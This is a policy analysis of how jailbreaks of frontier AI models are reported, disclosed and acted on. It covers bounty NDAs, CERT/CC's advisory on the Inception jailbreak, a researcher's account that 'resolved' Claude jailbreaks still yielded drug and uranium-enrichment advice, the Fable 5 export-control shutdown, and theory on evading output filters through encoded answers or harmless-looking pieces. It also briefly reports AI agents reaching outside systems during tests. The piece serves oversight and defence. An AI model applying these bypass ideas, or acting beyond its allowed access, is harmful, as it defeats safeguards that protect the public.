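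Google's existing routes don't work well for reporting jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback button, they could label a single answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and had no way to follow up. The legal form included a question about why the content was unlawful in the user's country and a warning that submitting the form did not guarantee action. Someone with a reusable method for extracting weapons advice could report only one bad answer at a time, and Google would learn very little about the method.

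Emailing SpaceXAI was no more effective. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. One unanswered email can't show how the company treats reports in general, but this report was among the most serious a developer could receive.

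Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some of the silence is deliberate. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. They also point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though OpenAI later retreated from that support. The testimony shows that developers worry about liability, but not that they ignore reports because of it, and understaffing would produce the same silence.

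The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, although only two of the three had a dedicated route for reporting jailbreaks. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The category covers much more than reporting, so the grade is little help to someone deciding where to report a jailbreak.

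### What the non-disclosure agreements cover

An NDA can stop a finder from giving attackers a working method before the developer fixes it, and from publishing biology answers that may be dangerous even after the fix. The bounty agreements restrict much more than this. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

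A participant therefore can't tell anyone that a jailbreak existed, that the developer took four months to fix it, or that the developer rejected the submission as trivial. It is also unclear whether the participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so leaving other developers unwarned may be the most harmful effect of the agreements.

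These terms put some capable people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that reactions to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 were largely critical on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Commenters objected that participants had no recourse after a rejection and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report what they found. One wrote that the subject was very much in their area but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stay away. Still, Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, makes the same objection about software, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

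Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower agreements that would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. The finder would be free to describe the work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a set period had passed, and to tell governments and other affected developers before then.

Under such terms, a finder might announce, "I found a universal biology jailbreak of this model in March, and it worked until June." That would embarrass the developer but teach attackers almost nothing. The hard part is deciding how general a description has to be. A skilled reader could rebuild some jailbreaks from one sentence about the underlying idea, so a single rule for every finding would probably be too strict or too loose.

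They ask developers for three other changes as well:

- Developers should publish the rubric they use to grade reports, in enough detail that an expert could apply it. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the number of times it did so would appear in published statistics.
- Programmes should run all year and cover both cyber and weapons-related jailbreaks. Many bounties last a month or two and target one product.
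- Developers should routinely share jailbreak data and defences with one another, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data.

The appeal seems the most valuable of these to finders, because the company that assigns the grade is now also the one that a high grade would hurt. The rubric is easier to publish for cybersecurity than for biology, where detailed examples of a serious result could help an attacker. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide rating system, which could supply part of a common rubric.

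### How software security handles a flaw

Software companies and the researchers who find flaws in their products argued for years over when to publish those flaws. They settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the company a limited time to fix it, and then publishes.

When a flaw affects several companies, the finder can take it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 CERT/CC has accepted reports, contacted every affected company, helped to arrange fixes and published advisories afterwards. Companies can ask for more time before the finding is published, but they cannot block publication permanently.

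The deadline gives the developer a reason to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a public post gives a jailbreak to 1,000 people and the developer fixes it three days later. That is 3,000 person-days of use. Now suppose the finder reports it privately and five other people discover it independently. If the developer fixes it in 30 days, the total is 5 × 30 = 150 person-days. If the developer does nothing until the finder posts it on day 90, then fixes it in three days, the total is about 5 × 90 + 3,000 = 3,450 person-days.

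Let q be the chance that the developer fixes the jailbreak within the 30 days. Waiting is better on average when

150q + 3,450(1 − q) < 3,000

which holds whenever q is above about 14%. A finder should therefore usually report first, even to a developer with a poor record. The sum treats all users as equally dangerous, though, and for a weapons jailbreak one competent user could outweigh a thousand curious ones. In that case the finder might never publish the method, and could use the deadline only to reveal that the developer had left it unfixed.

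### CERT/CC tries it on a jailbreak

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has already handled jailbreaks this way. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two methods that worked on many companies' models with almost the same wording. The researcher David Kuszmar reported one of them, which he called Inception. CERT/CC listed eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

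CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published its advisory on 25 April, 50 days later. Meta had 38 days' notice and X, then listed as Grok's vendor, had 17. The advisory described the idea behind each jailbreak but didn't include the prompts.

Of the seven companies listed in the advisory, only DeepSeek had supplied a statement. The advisory's "Solution" section reported that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services. But the entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X all had the status "Unknown", so readers couldn't tell which of those companies had fixed anything.

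CERT/CC had named DeepSeek among the affected services, but DeepSeek's entry read "Not Affected". DeepSeek argued in its reply that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. It didn't claim that the method failed, so the two organisations could agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether there was a vulnerability to disclose.

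### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A report is harder to keep secret when it affects many companies, as also happens when a flaw in shared code affects hundreds of products. If each of eight companies independently has a 5% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 34%. With jailbreaks, the companies may also need quite different fixes, because they share a weakness but not the code that causes it. If the embargo lasts until the slowest company is ready, the fastest has to wait to publish a problem it has already dealt with.

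Fixes differ more fundamentally. A software patch can often remove a flaw completely, and anyone with the new version can check, whereas a classifier patch lowers a jailbreak's success rate and may still let a reworded version through. CNAS traces this to how machine learning works. A model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, so it only approximates that boundary, and attackers can look for places where the approximation is wrong.

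An embargo that lasts "until the fix" needs a definition of a fix. One option is to count a jailbreak as fixed when the original prompts and a set of new variations succeed less often than an agreed rate. A developer could meet that standard in one release and fail it in the next, so it would have to repeat the test on every new model.

Publishing a jailbreak also does less good than publishing a software flaw. When CERT/CC announces a flaw, the owners of affected machines learn that they need to install an update, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install because the developer changes the safeguards for everyone. Companies that build products on the model can add their own filters, and other developers can test for the same weakness, but the main benefit to the public is being able to hold the developer to account, which doesn't require the full method. For an open-weight model,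 publishing the method can do lasting harm because copies already on people's computers will never get the fix.

### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

Inception came up again on 14 July 2026, when IEEE Spectrum published Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. The article described several methods that worked on nearly all major language models. Kuszmar called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research.

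iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report dated 5 December, gives a researcher's account of what followed. The researcher is almost certainly Kuszmar, since the site links to the July article and the jailbreak is again Inception. He had found seven jailbreaks, which drew out recipes for Molotov cocktails, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up uranium enrichment. Two worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

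A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, he tried Inception again and found exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the launch to 19 November, so the retest came about 20 months after CERT/CC first notified the company. He says Anthropic didn't answer his reports. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly by 5 December.

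If the account is accurate, the failure is fairly basic, because a developer can save every prompt from a closed report and run it against each new model at almost no cost. Perhaps Anthropic fixed the models it was selling at the time and a later one lost the protection, or perhaps "resolved" meant only that someone had closed the ticket. Neither the finder nor anyone reading the account can tell which happened.

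The severity is much less clear, and depends on which Claude model answered and how much usable detail it gave. CERT/CC had called the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own, and instructions for a Molotov cocktail provide very little uplift. Advice on uranium enrichment sounds far worse, but it could be anything from an encyclopedia summary to real engineering help. Anthropic might reasonably have given the report low priority. If so, it could have told the researcher, who would at least have known that somebody had read the report.

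The report also shows a gap between Anthropic's two programmes. The open programme accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks, and the bounty accepts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones from people Anthropic has accepted into it. A method that produces instructions for making drugs and petrol bombs seems to fall outside both, even when it might also work on something worse.

According to iGuRu.gr, the researcher connected the jailbreak with cases in which Claude agents had got into outside systems. He probably meant the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic reported that all four happened during cybersecurity tests, when a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. This part of his argument looks weak because the models were running without the cyber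 safeguards that protect the released versions, so the incidents didn't require a jailbreak.

### An independent clearinghouse

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an organisation that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would accept reports all year, verify who sent them, and grade them against one rubric with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers finance, and release figures on how often jailbreaks appear and how long developers take to patch each model.

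This would give finders one reporting route instead of half a dozen inconsistent ones. It would also ensure that a second developer is warned, which a finder bound by the first developer's NDA may not be able to do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say less about the proposal's drawbacks. A single store of working jailbreaks for every major model would be very valuable to a thief, and an organisation that depends on the developers for funding would have to publish figures that make some of them look bad.

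A government-run version would avoid the funding problem. Under CNAS's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) would grade jailbreaks, receive the reports and authorise publication. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Some people who find jailbreaks would hesitate to report them this way, because the NSA gathers intelligence partly by breaking into foreign systems and could have its own uses for an undisclosed jailbreak. Anthropic quotes the US government's stated position that disclosing a new software vulnerability is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases, which allows for exceptions.

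Parts of a clearinghouse already exist. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. Developers could use it to warn each other within hours. But it doesn't give outside finders anywhere to send a report. The public also can't see how much the members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish this.

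Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws straight into CERT/CC's process, so people who find flaws can report them without being accepted by a bounty team. The tool is at an early stage, and it can't make a developer respond. CERT/CC's process for the Inception jailbreak in 2025 had named contacts, a deadline and a public advisory, but six of the seven companies listed in the advisory had no statement there when it was published.

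## Deciding whether a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model

A jailbreak report normally leads to a patch at most. In June 2026, however, a report from Amazon led to the shutdown of Fable 5 for every customer. The bypass it described would presumably rate CJS-0 on the severity scale Anthropic published weeks later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the episode the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

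### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government hadn't objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about its findings. At least five other companies called them that evening or the next morning.

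Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

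On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, from the Mythos 5 restrictions. *The Once and Future Fable 5* reports that more than 100 institutions, all American, regained access. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off the market. That order makes sense if officials trusted a list of named users more than filters.

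Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to US organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

### Why the government used export law

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed AI model. Export law offered a fast substitute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately notifying it that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters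 fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

Export law also applies within the United States. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

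It is much less clear that anyone exports anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the controlled item might be. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, fit the law best. But they don't leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The model's individual answers might also qualify, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks.

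Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this second theory supports the directive. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, restricted the models themselves without specifying particular outputs or the controlled items they would help someone build.

The remaining theory, that giving someone access to the running model is an export, is the broadest and the weakest. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

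Commerce could answer that a rival with access to a model can copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. A skilled person can do that with a lot of work, but the deemed-export rule still excludes the version that runs.

The choice of theory affects how much a developer's safeguards matter. If the export is a dangerous answer, good filters prevent the offence, and a jailbreak makes it possible again. If the export is access to the model, filters are legally irrelevant, and Commerce could restrict a model that nobody has jailbroken.

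The directive also applied more broadly than its stated grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The directive covered foreign nationals of every country, which Mayer Brown describes as unprecedented.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

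### How a nationality rule stopped everyone

Anthropic could block whole countries, and was already keeping foreign adversaries out, but it had no reliable way to check a user's citizenship in real time. A customer in Ohio might be a Canadian citizen, and a company account might serve 5,000 Americans and one engineer from India.

Checking nationality is harder when software sends the requests. Greenberg Traurig warns that the rule could cover requests from internal tools, autonomous agents and products that don't show users which model they call. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the people behind each of those requests, many of whom weren't its direct customers. The directive was already in force, so shutting the models down was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

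The rule was a poor match for the problem because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans with the bypass still working.

The directive also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who already had the cybersecurity abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might expose. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

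### The government's case

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the directive. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon* (2026), Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

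NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the episode by fixing the bypass or pausing access, but had dismissed the bypass as isolated.

The controls were therefore partly a response to Anthropic's attitude. Attitude matters because a regulator that sees one bypass can't know how many others exist and has to judge whether the company will look for them and act on what it finds.

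Officials also had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from other models that could do everything in Amazon's report. One official told Axios that other models didn't reach the bar set by Mythos and so weren't national security threats. On this view, a small bypass matters more when the model behind the filters is more dangerous, because the next bypass could expose much more. This is the best argument for the directive, but it depends on Fable 5's underlying abilities, which were the same on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead.

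At the July hearing, Kessler denied that the decision had rested on a phone call from Amazon, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said evaluating models was the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The directive came less than a day after Amazon's call, so any new evaluation of the bypass must have been quick, and the government has not published one.

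### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it had met its own standard. Its standard was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch people who used them. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and previously known.

Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked questions normal defenders would ask. Anthropic had invited her to read the report, but her view fits the later finding that much weaker models could reproduce the results.

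Anthropic warned that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That is plausible because the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and narrow ones are easier to find.

The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process, set out in law and grounded in technical facts. Amodei had published a similar proposal days before the directive.

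Some critics suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext for the controls. The administration had been fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes one critic who thought officials weren't seriously frightened by the model. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Outsiders can't determine the government's motives, but those motives would have mattered less if outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 failed a published standard.

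### Guardrails that nobody can get around

WIRED reported in June that officials wanted guardrails that users could not get around, and that experts considered this impossible. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter similarly said officials feared that prompts could bypass safeguards against cyberattacks, bioweapons and other dangers.

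The experts are right about current models. Even if a developer closed every gap that testers found, nobody could prove that no others remained.

A guardrail can be impossible to circumvent only if the model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses so much that it becomes useless. So officials who insist on such a guardrail are in effect asking for a weaker model or fewer users.

Anthropic's new classifier didn't meet that standard either, because it didn't block Amazon's technique every time. The government lifted the controls anyway.

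### What Anthropic promised

In the letter that ended the controls, which Baran quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an updated evaluation of the risk that the models would reach hostile users. He also cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic did not meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

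Anthropic published its own, more detailed list:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and hand over new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its threat reports before publication.
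- It will set up teams for joint security research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Most of these promises concern future models and jailbreaks. They would have done little about Amazon's bypass, which the new classifier dealt with. But they do address the officials' complaint that Anthropic hadn't taken the report seriously, because the company can no longer decide alone who hears about a significant finding.

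According to Anthropic, CAISI praised the safeguards Fable 5 launched with as well as the improved ones. That seems to conflict with the original decision, because Commerce treated the launch safeguards as too weak on 12 June, and Kessler said CAISI assesses models for the government. CAISI might still have considered them too weak for this particular model. Its full findings would show whether it did, but the public has only Anthropic's summary.

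### Voluntary review, with a penalty

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on how the government should handle such models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

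Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often count them from the public release. A public launch could therefore come well over a month after the government's access began. The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

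OpenAI followed the new process before it was fully designed. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. It also said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

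Within a month, the same administration forced one model off the market over a narrow bypass and cleared another, GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the UK institute had repeatedly found universal cyber jailbreaks. Officials might say that GPT-5.6 fell below the Mythos bar, but outsiders can't check this because the bar is classified.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order an involuntary preapproval scheme in practice. Kessler gave both claims some support at the hearing. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

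A developer can still decline the review without breaking the order, but having seen what happened to Anthropic, it is less free to refuse in practice. The arrangement also gives developers less assurance than a licence would, because a licence usually specifies which rules its holder has satisfied. Anthropic told the government about Fable 5 in advance and heard no objection, but had to withdraw the model three days after launch.

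### A framework nobody can read

According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the administration finished its framework on time but wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, listed basic facts that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal for jailbreaks, because if developers couldn't show models to the UK institute before launch, they would lose the testers who have broken their safeguards most consistently.

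The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government reached an agreement with the group about the request in September, but The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials then declined to produce the key documents.

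The refusal still revealed some information, because the government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes that list, dated 30 October. The withheld records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages, sent between 25 June and 17 September, in which the government told AI developers which partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore approving early users five weeks before the framework existed, and continued well after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

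For the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft of the executive order from May. It withheld that too.

There is some justification for secrecy, because a published test of cyber abilities could show attackers which tasks the government fears most, and the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists. But these reasons don't justify withholding the procedure, such as who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, but warns that a process that depends on White House discretion could become permanent without public input.

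Members of Congress from both parties have objected. Some questioned the legal basis within a week, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). In July, a Democratic and a Republican representative introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model hacked a startup during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). As of early December, the framework still appeared secret, and Commerce didn't appear to have publicly restricted another model over a jailbreak.

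### Does a developer have to report a jailbreak?

The government learned of the June bypass through a phone call from Amazon. No incident-reporting law would have required Anthropic to report it. The main rules for frontier developers mostly cover harm that has already happened.

| Rules | What a developer has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
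| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Broadly the same events | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers choose to sign | Serious incidents involving the model, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, disrupted critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 sets a high threshold by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Russian espionage operation that Anthropic reported in September hit more than 20 organisations but probably fell below that threshold. Under the EU code, it might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days.

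A jailbreak that has hurt nobody is therefore not reportable as an incident under any of the three, however powerful it is. If a researcher found a universal biology jailbreak and the developer patched it within days, it would not appear in the official records. The EU code comes closest to covering such a jailbreak. Signatories must update the safety report they give the European Commission's AI Office if something materially undermines their case that a model's risks are acceptable, and a universal jailbreak could do that.

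A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if the failure clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, so a serious jailbreak could have qualified even if it harmed no one. The version the governor negotiated follows California's definitions much more closely.

Anthropic's promise to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks goes beyond all these rules, but it binds only Anthropic, which also decides what is significant. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, with a power to investigate. A duty to report jailbreaks would need a severity threshold, because officials would otherwise receive thousands of reports of harmless bypasses.

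### Three standards for withdrawal

Governments and developers could withdraw a model after any bypass of its safeguards, only after a bypass that demonstrably makes attackers more capable, or only when the risk remaining after all safeguards is too high. These standards lead to different decisions in real cases.

| Case | Any bypass | Demonstrated uplift | Risk after all safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
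| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | Withdraw | Keep | Keep while patching |
| The UK institute's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol before launch | Don't release | Don't release until OpenAI blocks them, unless other models give the same help | Release if the known ones are blocked and monitoring can catch enough of the rest |
| Invented case: a public prompt that gives novices working help with a dangerous pathogen | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw, or block all biology until there is a patch |

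The any-bypass standard is quick to apply and needs no expert judgement. It also protects against narrow bypasses being broadened, as when the UK institute extended a single-question jailbreak of Fable 5 to long tasks within days. But no frontier model would stay on sale under this standard. A competitor or anyone else with a grudge could force a model's withdrawal with a screenshot of one reproducible jailbreak, and developers would have good reason to stop looking for jailbreaks themselves.

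Requiring demonstrated uplift before withdrawing a model would have led to the better decision in June, since the comparison with weaker models found no uplift. The review took about two weeks, but Anthropic could probably have done much of the work in days, and a government could reasonably ask for a short pause in the meantime. In biology, demonstrating uplift takes much longer and may be too dangerous to attempt, so strictly requiring proof would keep a model online during the weeks when people most needed protection from it.

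Uplift also doesn't show how many people will use a jailbreak. That depends on who knows it, how soon the developer can patch it and how well monitoring works. Suppose a patch takes three days, and estimate the expected harm of leaving the model up until then:

expected harm = attackers who get the technique × chance of avoiding detection × added chance that their attack succeeds × damage if it does

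In a hypothetical case, the person who reports a jailbreak keeps it private, and two attackers find it independently. Each has a 50% chance of avoiding detection, the model adds 1 percentage point to their chance of success, and a successful attack does $100 million of damage. The expected harm is 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million. If someone posts the jailbreak and 200 attackers get it, the expected harm rises to $100 million. If three days without the model would cost its users $20 million, the developer should keep it running in the first case and withdraw it in the second, even though the model helps each attacker equally in both.

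If a weaker model gives the same help, the jailbreak adds nothing to the chance of success, so its expected harm is zero. The third standard therefore includes the uplift standard, and it is the best of the three for a hosted model. It also explains why a stronger model deserves more caution, since both the added chance and the damage could be larger.

Its weakness is that the developer holds most of the numbers. Only Anthropic could search Fable 5's logs for other people using Amazon's technique, and a company about to lose its main product will tend to give a low estimate. Nobody could check that estimate in the 90 minutes Anthropic says it had. The early access and joint testing Anthropic agreed to in June would help, because officials could assess the safeguards before an emergency.

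The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a power suits the problem fairly well because it could allow a pause of a few days on credible evidence of uplift, then require the government to show a high remaining risk to extend the pause. The pause would need to expire automatically, or a model could stay offline while people argued about severity.

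Withdrawal also isn't the only way to reduce the risk. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have sent all security-related work there for a few days while it tested Amazon's report, though it would have had to include ordinary code review because the technique looked like it. Programmers would have complained, but the change wouldn't have affected people using Fable 5 for unrelated work, such as translating a contract.

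## Limiting the capability instead of the output

Withdrawing Fable 5 dealt with one jailbreak by taking the model away from everyone. A developer that doubts its filters has less drastic options, but must choose most of them before launch. It can delay the release, or offer the model only to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge after training (unlearning). It can also guard against theft and copying, since a copy of the model comes without the developer's filters.

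| Measure | What it limits | If the model's weights become public |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying release | When outsiders can use the model | Protection ends |
| Vetting users | Who can use it | Protection ends |
| Filtering the training data | What the model learns | Protection lasts until someone retrains the model on the missing material |
| Unlearning | What the model can still produce | Protection usually ends after brief retraining |
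| Preventing theft and copying | Who can run the model without filters | No longer applies |

### What theorists have proved about filters

Some of the argument for limiting capability is mathematical. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered a filter that judges whether the meaning of a model's answer is acceptable. They assumed that the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read. They also counted a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decode it.

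Under these assumptions, some code turns a forbidden text into any harmless-looking answer you choose. The filter can't rule out that the user has that code. If P is the set of answers the filter permits, there are only two consistent possibilities:

P = nothing, or P = every possible answer

This result concerns certainty and is a much weaker guide to what usually happens. A soup recipe could in principle be a coded weapon design, but an attacker would need a code whose output happened to read as a recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often don't know which answers a filter permits, and that models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions. The theorem also covers only filters on answers. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the request as well, so it has a chance of detecting something odd.

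They also argue, more practically, that an attacker can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Their example is ransomware, since many of its functions also appear in ordinary software. A filter that judges one conversation at a time can't stop this, because each answer is harmless on its own.

The attacker does need to know how the parts fit together, so the method should help experts more than novices, though a model might supply some of that knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic caught the Moscow procurement manager through monitoring, although each individual request was mundane. A developer could also permit only answers from a pre-approved list, but few people would pay for such a limited model.

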